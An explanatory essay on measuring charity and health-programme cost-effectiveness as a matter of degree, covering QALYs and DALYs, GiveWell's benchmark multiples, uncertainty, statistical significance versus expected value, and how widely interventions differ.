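# Effectiveness as a matter of degree: ranking interventions by cost-effectiveness and strength of evidence

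## What cost-effectiveness measures, and why evidence about it comes in degrees

Cost-effectiveness is the amount of good an intervention does per dollar, compared with what would have happened without it. Health services use it to decide which medicines to pay for, and some foundations and charity evaluators use it to decide where a donation will help most. Both the good a dollar does and the strength of the evidence for it come in degrees, though people often simply call a charity "effective" or "ineffective". Global health has the best-documented methods for assessing both, in part because GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that researches programmes in poor countries and directs donors' money to them, publishes its calculations and the judgements behind them.

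### Good per dollar, compared with what

An *intervention* is a type of action that someone can fund, such as giving vitamin A capsules to young children. A *programme* is one organisation's delivery of an intervention in one place, and the same intervention can be much more cost-effective in one country than in another. Vitamin A costs about $1 to $2 per child per year. *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs*, a 2026 GiveWell podcast, gives estimates of $1,000 to $8,500 per life saved with it, depending on the location. Cost-effectiveness is therefore a property of a particular grant more than of a type of action, and GiveWell (2021) calculates it separately for each funding opportunity.

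The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the money. If a health ministry would have bought the same mosquito nets anyway, a donor who pays for them has protected nobody new. Cost-effectiveness therefore depends on which counterfactual analysts use. In *Methods for the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Interventions for Priority Setting*, an update to the World Health Organization's method, the same option has a different cost-effectiveness when analysts measure it from current practice than when they measure it from a starting point of no costs and no effects.

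GiveWell (2025) notes that its model for a $1.4 million grant for mass treatment with deworming drugs in Kenya assumes that, without the funding, children would catch worms as often as they did before treatment began. But surveys found that infection with soil-transmitted worms had dropped from about 32% in 2012 to about 6% in 2021–22. A child who misses a year of pills now is much less likely to be infected than the model assumes, so the model probably overstates the benefit of continuing treatment.

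Measuring good also requires a unit, and health economists commonly use two that combine length of life with its quality. A *QALY* (quality-adjusted life year) is a year of perfect health gained, so a treatment that adds two years of life at a quality people rate at 0.5 yields one QALY. A *DALY* (disability-adjusted life year) is a year of healthy life lost, so a programme does good by averting DALYs. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* that the units differ because researchers devised QALYs to judge the quality of health care and DALYs to add up the burden of disease across the world.

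*Global burden of Alzheimer's disease and other dementias attributable to smoking* illustrates DALYs with a person who develops Alzheimer's at 50 and dies at 65, in a country where life expectancy is 80. Early death accounts for 15 DALYs. The 15 years of illness, at a severity weight of 0.449, add another 6.7, for a total of 21.7. A drug that delayed the illness by five years without postponing death would avert 5 × 0.449, or about 2.2 DALYs.

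Health economists usually report cost per unit of benefit, so a lower number is better. NICE, which assesses medicines for Britain's National Health Service, has used a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY since April 2026. Charity evaluators tend to report benefit per dollar, so a higher number is better.

A ratio of either kind can be average or marginal. *Average* cost-effectiveness is the total good divided by the total cost, while *marginal* cost-effectiveness is the good that the next dollar does. *Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening*, a paper on bowel-cancer screening in Australia, illustrates the difference with hypothetical figures. One option costs $145,000 and gains 150 years of life, at $967 per year. A bigger option costs $300,000 and gains 250 years, at an average of $1,200 per year. But someone already paying for the smaller option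 would spend $155,000 more to gain 100 more years, at $1,550 per extra year.

Donors mostly face this marginal question, since the charity already exists and has some money. The next dollar often does less than the average one. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary, further donations to many charities become less cost-effective in the long run as the charities grow. But a charity that has already paid for its warehouse and staff may do more with the next dollar than its average suggests. Average costs include fixed costs such as a hospital building, as *Health Economic Assessment* explains, and marginal costs usually leave them out.

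### Estimates and the errors in them

Analysts don't observe cost-effectiveness directly but calculate it from several quantities, including the size of the effect in trials, the local death rate, the share of children the programme reaches and the cost of reaching them. The result is a *point estimate*, a single best guess given without its range, such as "$4,000 per life saved".

The *standard error* is the typical size of the error in an estimate. If a trial estimates that an intervention cuts deaths by 19%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the true figure could easily be 14% or 24%. When errors follow a bell curve, the estimate falls within one standard error of the truth about two times in three, and within two standard errors about 95 times in 100. Larger samples give stronger evidence by reducing the standard error, but halving it takes about four times as many people.

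A standard error from a trial covers only the luck of the sample, so it isn't the only sense in which evidence comes in degrees. Vitamin A has an unusually strong record, with 11 large randomised trials in which child deaths fell by 19% on average. But most of those trials took place 30 to 40 years ago, when infectious disease and vitamin A deficiency were more common, and a newer large trial in India found a much smaller effect. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 27* (2026) gives a fall of between 1% and 11% for the places it models today. The trials are good evidence that the capsules saved lives, but much weaker evidence about how many lives they save now.

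People also weigh new evidence against what they already believe. A *prior* is what someone believes about a quantity before seeing a piece of evidence, and a *posterior* is what they believe after taking it into account. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, describes how GiveWell updated its view of cash transfers. GiveWell used to assume that cash made recipients' neighbours slightly worse off, and set its adjustment at minus 5%. It then considered a Kenyan study by Egger and colleagues, which estimated that every $1,000 given out produced $2,500 of local economic activity. GiveWell's posterior was a sizeable gain for neighbours, but well below the study's figure, partly because that figure had large standard errors. The formal version of this partial change is called *shrinkage*. GiveDirectly thinks some of GiveWell's caution is misplaced, and GiveWell itself calls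 its adjustment "highly subjective".

*Expected value* is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. A reply to readers in the comments on GiveWell's 2016 post *Deworming might have huge impact, but might have close to zero impact* illustrates it with a bet in which a player pays $1 to draw a card and wins $1,000 if it is the ace of spades. The player loses about 98% of the time, but the expected value of a draw is $1,000 ÷ 52, or about $19.

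Using expected value for health means treating one extra year of life for certain as equal to a 50% chance of two extra years. Turner and colleagues list this as a standard assumption behind the QALY and report that people in studies of survival gambles consistently depart from it. The assumption seems easier to defend for a funder, who can spread money over many separate bets, than for a patient, who has only one life.

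### Three questions inside "is it effective?"

Haynes (1999), in *Can it work?*, describes how the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane asked separately whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions, whether it does work in ordinary practice, and whether it is worth the resources it uses. Cochrane used "effectiveness" only for the second question, and Haynes adds that almost all clinical trials address the first.

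A donor who asks whether a charity is effective usually wants to know whether it does any good, whether that has been proven, and whether it is good enough to fund. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

In 2016, GiveWell recommended deworming programmes even though most of its staff thought them more likely than not to have little or no impact. The drugs certainly cut the number of worms, at $0.50 to $1 per person treated, but there was little evidence of short-term gains in health. The case rested mostly on one Kenyan trial whose participants earned considerably more ten years later. Worm infections in that trial were four to five times as heavy as in the places where the charities worked in 2016, flooding had raised them further, and nobody could explain how the pills might lead to higher earnings. GiveWell's staff therefore counted only 1% to 2% of the measured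 effect. Because that effect was large and the drugs were cheap, even this small fraction made the programmes 5 to 10 times as cost-effective as giving cash.

That verdict applied to a particular time and place. GiveWell no longer has high confidence in continued deworming. In the 2025 grant, it continued support in four Nigerian states, where infection is still moderate, while preparing to leave Kenya and Pakistan.

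Seven randomised trials have tested GiveDirectly's cash transfer programme, and recipients are measurably better off years later. Few charities have evidence this strong. Yet GiveWell has directed no money to the programme since 2015, because it estimates that other programmes do several times as much good per dollar.

The three questions depend on two quantities, how much good a dollar does and how well that amount is known. A programme does some good if the amount is above zero. It counts as proven if the evidence is precise enough to rule out zero, and as good enough to fund if the amount meets a threshold set by a funder. Both quantities are continuous, so people can agree on the facts and still disagree about where to draw the line between yes and no.

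### The benchmark, and what "10x" means

Comparing programmes that save lives, cure disability and raise incomes requires a common scale. GiveWell (2025) uses a "unit of value", equal to the good of doubling one person's consumption (the goods and services they use) for one year. Saving the life of a five-year-old counts as 134 units, and preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability counts as 2.3. GiveWell set these weights by combining its staff's views with surveys of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya and about 70 large donors. It calls the weights subjective and says it is not satisfied with them. They are judgements about value rather than evidence, so no further trial will settle how many doublings of consumption equal a life.

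The *benchmark* is a fixed reference value on this scale. GiveWell (2026) defines it by the cost of doubling the consumption of someone who lives on $2.15 a day. This works out to about 0.003 units of value per dollar, or about $333 per unit. That is less than a year's consumption at $2.15 a day ($785), because the $2.15 is adjusted for purchasing power, and fewer actual dollars buy the same goods in a poor country.

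A programme at "10x" does ten times as much good per dollar as the benchmark, or about 0.03 units. With $100,000 it produces about 3,000 units, against 300 at the benchmark. If all the good came from saving five-year-olds, the programme would save about 22 lives at roughly $4,500 each, compared with two lives at the benchmark. GiveWell estimated its latest vitamin A grant at 25x, even after cutting the effect on deaths far below the trial average. Its *funding bar*, the lowest multiple at which it will make a grant, was 6x in May 2026.

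Older documents use multiples of "cash" because, until November 2025, the benchmark was based on an older GiveWell estimate for GiveDirectly's own programme. By then, new evidence on cash had led GiveWell to raise its estimate for that programme to three or four times the old value. If the benchmark had risen too, every other programme's multiple would have dropped by the same factor, even though the programmes did as much good as before. GiveWell (2025) introduced the present benchmark, which doesn't depend on any one charity and leaves out effects on health, mortality and the wider local economy. GiveWell chose the new method partly because it gave nearly the same number, about 0.003, so an old "10x cash" and a new "10x" mean much the same. GiveWell now rates cash transfers at 3x to 4x.

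The multiples are less exact than they look. GiveWell calls its numbers "extremely rough" and uses them mainly to find large differences and to tell whether a programme meets the bar. Multiples from different funders also can't be compared directly. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, measures against a different reference, and its multiples run into the thousands.

### Four invented programmes

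Real estimates rarely come with a single figure for their uncertainty, so we use four invented programmes whose estimates do. Their numbers stay the same throughout and are given in multiples of the benchmark. We assume that each standard error covers all uncertainty about the estimate, including whether old results still hold, and not just sampling error.

| Programme | Estimated cost-effectiveness | Standard error |
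|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 10 |
| C | 14 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 1 |

The programmes rank B, C, A, D from highest to lowest estimate, and the ranking by precision is the reverse. D's range, two standard errors either side of its estimate, is 5x to 9x, so D almost certainly does several times as much good as the benchmark but less than ten times as much. B has the highest estimate, but its range is 0x to 40x, so it could be the best purchase of the four or do almost nothing.

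## What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Sorting programmes into "effective" and "ineffective" requires a cut-off. Suppose a donor calls a programme effective if its estimate is at least 10x. Programme A, at exactly 10x, counts as effective and another programme at 9.9x doesn't, although A's standard error of 2 is too large to tell them apart. Programme B, at 20x, gets the same label as A despite having twice the estimate.

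A lower cut-off has the same faults. All four programmes pass at 6x, GiveWell's funding bar in May 2026. If the estimates are taken at face value, $100,000 produces about 2,100 units of value through D and about 6,000 through B. On GiveWell's scale, that gap is worth as much as saving 29 five-year-olds, yet a donor who knows only that both programmes are effective has no reason to prefer either. A third category, such as "highly effective", would narrow the spread within each group but add a second cut-off between programmes that are nearly equal.

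Real cut-offs also change. In 2015, NICE was using a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, according to the Office of Health Economics, a British research body (OHE 2015). A medicine at £32,000 per QALY fell outside that range but falls inside the current one, £25,000 to £35,000, though it does patients no more good than before. The health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues had estimated that the National Health Service could gain an additional QALY by spending just under £13,000 more. If so, a service on a fixed budget that paid £20,000 per QALY for a medicine classed as good value gave up about one and a half QALYs elsewhere for each one it gained. OHE replied that a shortage of data had forced Claxton's team to make many strong assumptions, so the £13,000 estimate is uncertain.

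### Size, proof and a place on a list

Some people call a programme "effective" if its effect reaches a minimum size, others if it meets a minimum standard of proof, and others if it is on an evaluator's list. Below is one rule of each kind, applied to the four programmes.

| Rule for "effective" | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size: estimate of at least 10x | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Proof: estimate at least three standard errors above zero | yes | no | yes | yes |
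| List: one of the two highest estimates | no | yes | yes | no |

Only C passes every time. A charity's place on a list depends partly on the other entries. If B closed down, A would move into the top two without any change in its work. Absence from a list is harder to interpret, because the evaluator may have rejected the charity or never examined it.

Official verdicts can be just as ambiguous. *Assessment of medical device features in health technology assessment*, a 2025 review, sorted NICE's verdicts on medical devices into two groups, using the agency's definitions. "Recommended" covered both full and partial support. "Not recommended" covered both devices without significant benefits and devices that needed more research before routine use, so a hospital manager who saw only that label couldn't tell which was the case.

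### Statistical significance as a label

Researchers usually use *statistical significance* as their standard of proof. They assume the programme has no effect and calculate how often chance alone would produce an estimate at least as far from zero as theirs. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, they call the result significant. When errors follow a bell curve, a significant estimate is one at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

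All four programmes pass, with ratios of estimate to standard error of 5 for A, 2 for B, 3.5 for C and 7 for D. B only just passes. If its standard error were 10.5 instead of 10, its ratio would be 1.9 and people would call it unproven, though its estimate would still be 20x.

Ranking the programmes by the ratio itself gives D, A, C, B, the exact reverse of their order by estimated size. The ratio mixes how much good a programme does with how precisely researchers have measured it. If further research halved B's standard error and left the estimate at 20x, B's ratio would rise to 4 and B would overtake C, even though the programme had not changed.

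Zero is also the wrong comparison for most donors, since money that doesn't go to D can go to B. But none of the six possible pairs of programmes differs significantly, so a donor who waited for a significant winner would never give. C and D come closest, with a gap of 7 and, if their errors are independent, a standard error of about 4.1. The ratio is 1.7, below the 1.96 needed for significance.

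### Claxton's argument

According to Dakin and Wordsworth's *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*, Claxton argued in *The irrelevance of inference* (1999) that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its lead is statistically significant. On this view, uncertainty should mainly guide decisions about what research to do next.

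*Net benefit* puts health and money on one scale. For a new treatment compared with an old one,

net benefit = R × (extra health) − (extra cost),

where R is the most the service will pay for one unit of health. If the expected net benefit is above zero, the new treatment is the better choice.

Dakin and Wordsworth discuss a Scottish trial of 580 couples with unexplained infertility. Insemination led to about six more live births per 100 women than doing nothing, at £5,604 per extra birth. The difference in births was not significant, because luck alone would produce one that large about 9% of the time. An analyst who took "not significant" to mean "no difference" would recommend doing nothing, which is cheaper. Yet in studies that ask people what a birth is worth, the values range from £10,000 to £1 million. Even at £10,000, six births are worth £60,000 and cost about £34,000, so insemination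 has a net benefit of about £26,000 per 100 women.

Gabrio's *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a 2020 walk-through of Claxton's paper, stresses that the service cannot put the decision off, because keeping the old treatment is also a choice. Wrongly keeping the old treatment is as bad as wrongly replacing it, but a significance test favours the old treatment when the evidence is uncertain. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* (2018) adds that the test protects against seeing a difference where there is none. But if two treatments have equal net benefit, nothing is lost by choosing either one.

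Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, give an everyday example. A statistician who has to catch a train can take either of two buses. Past data suggest that one bus arrives in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, a difference far from statistically significant. The statistician should still take the first bus, and might collect more data on journey times for the next trip.

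Vickers and colleagues also work out how large a study would have to be to show a significant benefit. In their hypothetical study of 600 men, using a model that predicts prostate cancer avoids about nine biopsies per 100 men if doctors biopsy only men whose predicted risk is at least 10%. Showing a significant advantage at that threshold would take a study four or five times as large. At a threshold of 7.5% it would take about 12,000 men, and at 5% even 250,000 would probably not be enough. Doctors who insisted on significance would meanwhile go on doing biopsies that the model could have prevented.

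*Smaller clinical trials for decision making* (2018) examined what would have happened if a completed trial had enrolled fewer participants. The main result became more likely to lose statistical significance, but the conclusion about whether to adopt the intervention hardly changed. The intervention both saved money and improved health, which made adoption an easy decision, so the conclusion might change more in a closer case.

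Claxton's rule suits a chooser who is neutral about risk. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* (2025) gives an example in which a new treatment has a 0.65 probability of curing a patient and the old one 0.55, each with a standard deviation of 0.12. A risk-neutral chooser takes the new treatment and accepts a chance of roughly 28% that the old one is better. The rule also requires the *expected* benefit to reflect everything the chooser knows, including prior beliefs, so it may differ from the raw estimate. Claxton's rule therefore doesn't by itself make B the best buy.

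Reversing a decision also costs money. In a trial of a nasal steroid for 217 children with glue ear, the drug cost £347 per extra child cured, which looks like good value if a cure is worth £1,000. But Dakin and Wordsworth estimate at most a 65% chance that it raises the cure rate, and the steroid produced slightly fewer QALYs than a placebo while costing more. They suggest that a health service might pay for such a drug only as part of further research, because licensing a drug and later withdrawing it is expensive. This is a reason to include the cost of reversal in net benefit, but not to require statistically significant results.

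### The case for labels

Donors must decide whether to give, and many will spend only a few minutes on the decision. An evaluator who gives them a range of possible values leaves the hardest part of that decision to the people least equipped for it. Some programmes do nothing and others do harm, and donors have good reason to want those ruled out before comparing the rest.

A fixed standard of proof is also hard to manipulate. *The Precautionary Principle, Evidence-Based Medicine, and Decision Theory in Public Health Evaluation* (2016) contrasts evidence-based medicine, which allows only objective probabilities, with decision theory, which allows prior beliefs as well. An enthusiast who can choose the probabilities can calculate a high expected value for almost any intervention much more easily than they can produce a good trial result.

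GiveWell's 2010 blog post *Should charity evaluation be “fair”?* defends its policy of taking more care to avoid false positives (recommending charities that don't work) than false negatives (missing good charities). Critics thought this was unfair to charities whose results are hard to measure. GiveWell answered that evaluation is meant to direct money to where it does the most good, and that investors don't make allowances for a company because its industry is difficult. Donors need some good charities to give to, but they don't need a complete list.

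Recommending a programme that fails can be a worse mistake than leaving out one that works. Suppose donors can already give to programme A, and treat it as certain to be 10 times as cost-effective as a benchmark (10x). A new programme is worth 14x if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Leaving it out when it works loses 4x, while recommending it over A when it fails loses 10x. The new programme therefore deserves the money only if its chance of working is above 10 ÷ 14, or about 71%. If it were worth 40x when it worked, a chance above 25% would be enough.

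An evaluator who always required 95% confidence would reject the 14x programme with a 90% chance of success (expected value 12.6x) and the 40x programme with a 50% chance (expected value 20x). The conservative approach draws the same criticism in the 2016 comparison, because it protects against bad bets but doesn't produce the most health overall. A funder with many independent projects can pool the risks, so it needs that protection less.

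GiveWell itself didn't hold to a strict standard of proof. In 2010 it gave Partners in Health, a medical charity, two stars out of three while admitting it had little formal evidence about the quality of the charity's care. Laura Deaton, a reader, objected in the comments that this was how an evaluator ends up recommending ineffective charities. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, replied that rigorous studies already supported the treatments the charity delivered, such as malaria medicine and antiretroviral drugs for HIV. He also defined evidence of effectiveness as "observed phenomena that would be unlikely if programs were failing", and counted the charity's high profile and the scarcity of complaints about it as such evidence.

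Karnofsky's definition makes evidence a matter of degree, which seems right, but Deaton had a good answer to the examples. A high profile may reflect good marketing, and poor patients with nowhere else to go may not complain about bad care. If few people would complain whether care was good or bad, the lack of complaints is weak evidence by Karnofsky's definition. Drug trials gave much stronger evidence, though they didn't show how well the charity delivered the drugs.

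A cost-effectiveness scale can also identify useless and harmful programmes without a label. Programmes that do nothing score zero, and harmful ones score below zero. The nasal steroid's QALY estimate was negative. If the cut-off is 10x, the label "ineffective" puts the drug in the same group as D, even though D's range starts at 5x.

To decide what to fund, a funder needs only a ranking of the options, including holding on to the money. They can start with the best option and work down until the money runs out. The programme at which it runs out sets a funding bar, and a larger budget would lower that bar without changing anything about the programmes below it. A yes-or-no label can be a useful shorthand for "worth funding now, with this budget", but it misleads people who treat it as a fact about the charity.

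### Which step matters most?

If effectiveness is a matter of degree, changing people's minds may do more good at some points on the scale than at others. In *Which stage of effectiveness matters most?*, Grace (2013) asked whether it does more good to move people from clearly ineffective options to plausibly effective ones, or from plausibly effective options to very probably effective ones.

Grace described three classes of altruistic work. The first, such as building schools, expensive AIDS treatment and raising awareness of breast cancer, is very likely ineffective compared with what is possible. The second, such as pushing for immigration reform in the United States or changing policy debate in China, might turn out to be hugely important, but nobody can make a strong case that it beats many alternatives. The third, at least in theory, is work that people can reasonably expect to be much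 better than anything else available, though they disagree about what belongs in it.

Karnofsky counted antiretroviral drugs for AIDS in a charity's favour because trials had shown that they work. Grace put expensive AIDS treatment in the lowest class because the same money could do much more elsewhere. Both could be right, since Karnofsky was judging the evidence that treatment works and Grace was judging the good done per dollar.

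A yes-or-no label shows only one of Grace's steps. Under a strict standard of proof, hopeless and promising projects are both labeled "unproven", so the label doesn't show a donor's move from one to the other. A loose standard hides the move from promising to very probable, because both projects get the same label.

Answering Grace's question also requires numbers. Moving $1,000 from a programme at 1x to one at 10x gains about 27 units of value. Moving it from 10x to 20x gains about 30, although the first move multiplies the good by ten and the second only doubles it. Which step is better to encourage also depends on how many people would take each one. According to one summary of the post, Grace thought the second step was more likely to offer the larger gain but would need more research and higher intellectual standards.

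### Rough numbers and missing ranges

If numbers replace labels, people may trust the numbers too much. In *Good Judgment with Numbers*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2024) argues that people should use good judgement informed by numbers, rather than either obeying a calculation whatever it recommends or ignoring calculation altogether. He would give little weight to a speculative calculation that favours something like theft.

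The philosopher Leif Wenar criticized GiveWell for publishing estimates and then calling them very rough. He thought that giving any number projects confidence. Chappell replies that a person can state a best estimate without being sure of it, and that GiveWell's full reports describe how confident GiveWell is in its estimates.

A commenter called titotal thought Wenar's complaint had some merit, because people usually see the figures without the reports. An online page about the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, gave GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life saved with no range. A reader couldn't tell whether GiveWell meant $5,000 to $6,000 or $2,000 to $9,000. Chappell answered that a casual donor needs the best estimate in order to choose and can look up the rest, much as health officials promote vaccines without listing every caveat.

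Another commenter, Jason, took a middle position, and Chappell agreed with him. If a mechanic estimates $1,000 for a repair, the customer should expect that the bill might be $1,200 but could fairly object to $2,000, even if $1,000 was an honest average. People assume a modest range around an estimate, so an evaluator needs to say so when the real range is much wider, such as $500 to $50,000.

A commenter, Guive, asked what "best estimate" means. An option with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 99% chance of saving nobody will most likely save nobody, but it saves ten people in expectation. Chappell didn't know whether GiveWell meant the most likely result or the expected value, but he doubted that the two differ much for the fairly safe programmes it recommends. On Claxton's reasoning, Chappell is right that a single number is enough for choosing now, provided it is the expected value.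 The range that Titotal said was missing matters to anyone who wants to combine the figure with their own prior or decide whether the question needs more research.

### Effective at what?

Chappell mentions the familiar comparison between training one guide dog for $50,000 and restoring sight to a person with trachoma, an eye infection, for $50. Effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with its resources, say their approach is open to many moral views, causes and methods. In *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, Lim argues that they contradict this claim when they call donors to guide-dog charities misguided.

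According to Lim, trachoma charities and guide dog charities may serve different values. Preventing blindness abroad reduces loss of well-being, while guide dogs may also help to build a fair and inclusive society. The cost per case of blindness measures only the first aim. Effects on the second may take years to appear and are hard to count. Lim would restate the criticism to say that well-being is one value worth promoting and that trachoma charities promote it more effectively, which a donor can accept and still give to guide dogs.

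Lim still leaves room to criticise donors. If another charity does the same work in the same society more effectively, donors should switch to it. Lim also allows that effective altruists might show that all these values come down to well-being, or that their preferred charities serve inclusion better too, but they can't assume either.

The disagreement with Chappell is therefore about how many values are involved. In the comments on the 2024 post, Chappell rejects a columnist's claim that helping people consists of many things with no common measure. He argues that giving to homeless people nearby and giving to poor people far away both serve the single aim of helping people, and that one does it better. Lim's objection is strong when donors really hold a separate value, but weak when they chose a charity without thinking about it.

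Neither position is a reason to return to the yes-or-no label, since a charity can serve inclusion more or less well per dollar, just as it can serve health. Lim says the argument doesn't depend on different values being impossible to compare. Lim quotes figures of at least $40,000 for a guide dog and at most $100 for preventing one case of trachoma. A donor who cares about both aims and still pays for the dog is treating it as worth more than protecting 400 people from trachoma.

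## How widely interventions differ in cost-effectiveness

Donors lose little by relying on a yes-or-no label when the programmes that share it are nearly alike, but they lose a lot when one does fifty times as much good as another. Dividing options into "the best" and "the rest" is a fair summary when two or three are far better than the others, but when options range evenly from weak to strong, any dividing line separates some that are nearly equal.

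### Heavy tails

Suppose a funder can choose among ten programmes. The table shows how much good each programme does per dollar in two invented cases.

| Set | Good per dollar | Median | Mean | Share of total from top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 10 | 10 | 27% |
| Heavy-tailed | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 20, 60 | 2.5 | 10 | 80% |

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when a few extreme values supply much of the total. Suppose a donor choosing at random from either of two sets of programmes can expect 10 units of benefit, but the best programme provides 14 units in the first set and 60 in the second. In the second set, eight of the ten programmes fall below the mean, so the mean is a poor guide to the typical programme. The best programme in that set does 24 times as much good as the median and 6 times as much as the mean. Both multiples are correct,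 but they use different baselines.

Dividing programmes into "best" and "rest" suits the second set much better than the first, but it still hides the largest gap in the second set, which is between the top two programmes. Moving a dollar from the second best programme to the best gains 40 units of benefit, compared with 19 for moving it from the worst to the second best.

Heavy tails tend to appear when a quantity is the product of several others. Suppose cost-effectiveness is the product of how common a disease is, how well the treatment works and how cheap it is, and that each factor independently scores 1 or 5 with equal chance. The eight equally likely combinations give one product of 1, three of 5, three of 25 and one of 125. The best combination accounts for 58% of the total, though no factor varies more than fivefold. Statisticians call a distribution *lognormal* when the logarithms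 of its values follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, ratios describe the gaps between values better than differences do.

### Health interventions in poor countries

The best-known data come from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a World Bank compendium whose second edition appeared in 2006. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, Toby Ord (2013) ranked 108 interventions by its estimates of the DALYs each averts per $1,000. The estimates range from 0.02 to 300, with a median of 5. If a funder spent the same amount on every intervention, the top fifth would produce 80% of the benefit.

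Ord found large gaps even among interventions against a single disease, HIV/AIDS. Surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that often accompanies AIDS, was the least cost-effective. Antiretroviral drugs did about 50 times as much good per dollar as surgery, and preventing transmission from mother to child did five times as much as the drugs. Handing out condoms was roughly twice as cost-effective as preventing mother-to-child transmission, and educating high-risk groups such as sex workers was roughly twice as cost-effective as handing out condoms. Overall, education was about 1,400 times as cost-effective as surgery.

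The best intervention in the table is 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. This often-repeated ratio is so large mainly because the worst intervention achieves very little, and it would grow without limit as that intervention's value approached zero. Moving $1,000 from the worst intervention to the median gains about 5 DALYs, while moving it from the median to the best gains 295, a sixtyfold improvement.

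For a donor about whom nothing else is known, the mean is a fairer comparison than the median, because it is the average result of picking an intervention at random. Benjamin Todd makes this argument in *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), a survey of such datasets for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He calculated a mean of 23 DALYs per $1,000 for the 2006 table. The top 2.5% of interventions averaged 250, which is 52 times the median but 11 times the mean.

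The third edition, from 2017, has a similar shape. The fourth, the University of Bergen's *Disease Control Priorities 4*, has not yet replaced it as a league table, because the volume on value for money is still to come. The project lists two of its four planned volumes as published. The first, *Country-Led Priority Setting for Health*, from Alwan, Mirutse and colleagues, describes how countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Malawi have chosen which services to pay for. Moving from one global list towards national ones makes sense because cost-effectiveness depends so much on location. According to 80,000 Hours, the malaria death rate in Burkina Faso is about five times Kenya's and 50 times India's, and the benefit of a mosquito net varies in proportion.

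### Other fields

Todd found the same pattern in most of the other available collections. The table gives the main collections. "Top" means the average of the best 2.5% of interventions.

| Dataset | Unit | Median | Mean | Top | Top ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, poor countries (2006) | DALYs averted per $1,000 | 5 | 23 | 250 | 11 |
| Health, poor countries (2017) | DALYs averted per $1,000 | 4 | 17 | 170 | 10 |
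| Public health, UK | QALYs gained per £1,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 15 |
| Social policy, US | dollars of benefit per dollar | 5 | 22 | 360 | 16 |
| Schooling, poor countries | adjusted school years per $100 | 0.64 | 7.1 | 140 | 20 |
| Cutting carbon emissions | tonnes avoided per $1,000 | 10 | 23 | 180 | 8 |
| Schooling, UK | extra months of learning per £100 | 3.75 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 2 |

Choosing a country can matter as much as choosing an intervention. The best 2.5% of British public health measures produce fewer healthy years per pound than the average intervention in the 2006 table for poor countries.

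The top figures are fragile because the top 2.5% is only a handful of interventions in the larger datasets and a single one in the smaller ones. The data on schooling in poor countries cover 41 interventions, and the best one alone supplies nearly half the benefit that equal spending on all of them would produce. "The rest" can include programmes that make people worse off, but the American row leaves out about 70 of some 370 policies because their estimated benefits were negative.

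Cost-effectiveness varies less within narrower fields. Among American criminal justice programmes with positive benefits, the top 2.5% returned about $20 per dollar spent, compared with a mean of about $7. The toolkit for British schooling shows the least variation of all. Todd suggests this is because the toolkit covers fewer kinds of intervention and because most of its figures average many studies, which reduces error.

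### Why noisy estimates spread too widely

Every figure in these tables is a true value plus an error. If the errors have nothing to do with the true values, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

variance of estimates = variance of true values + variance of errors.

Measurement error makes any large set of estimates more spread out than the true values. If the true values have a standard deviation of 3 and the errors are independent of them with a standard deviation of 4, the estimates have a standard deviation of 5, since 9 + 16 = 25. Ten programmes that all did exactly 10 units of good, each measured with a standard error of 4, would typically yield estimates from about 4 to 16, so the best would appear four times as good as the worst.

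Error alone could account for most of the spread in the estimates for programmes A to D, which range from 7x to 20x. The variance of the four estimates is about 32, and the average variance of their errors is about 30. Programme B contributes most of that error variance, and four estimates are too few to establish how much the programmes really differ.

For heavy-tailed data, the same calculation works on a logarithmic scale. The estimates in the 2006 health table have a standard deviation of 0.96 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about nine. If the distribution were lognormal, an intervention two standard deviations above the median would do about 83 times as much good as the median one. If half the variance were error, the true standard deviation would be smaller, and an intervention two of those above the median would do about 23 times as much good.

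Error seems to account for a large share of the measured differences between interventions, though nobody knows exactly how much. The 2006 table gives mosquito nets 90 DALYs averted per $1,000. GiveWell's 2022 estimate of just under $5,000 per life saved in some countries is equivalent to about 6 DALYs per $1,000, if a life counts as 30 DALYs. 80,000 Hours attributes most of this fifteenfold drop to error in the original estimate and some of it to the best opportunities having been taken. The table's figure for deworming was even higher, but it was affected by spreadsheet errors. Todd also cites the economist Eva Vivalt, who found that a typical study's result differs from the average of earlier, similar studies by almost 100%.

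The tables also report past results. If 1,000 people buy lottery tickets and one wins, the payoffs differ enormously, even though every ticket was worth the same before the draw. Ord calculates that eradicating smallpox cost less than $15 per life saved, which is more cost-effective than anything in the 2006 table. But the campaign could have failed, so its expected value was lower when funders were deciding. Childhood vaccination is also among the most cost-effective interventions on record, but the Gates Foundation and aid agencies already pay for most of it.

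Cost-effectiveness tables also miss some real differences. Researchers tend to test ideas that look promising, so the tables leave out many hopeless projects. They also seldom include lobbying and scientific research, whose effects trials can't easily measure, though such work produced some of philanthropy's greatest successes. Some organisations also deliver the same intervention better than others, perhaps by a factor of two among plausible candidates.

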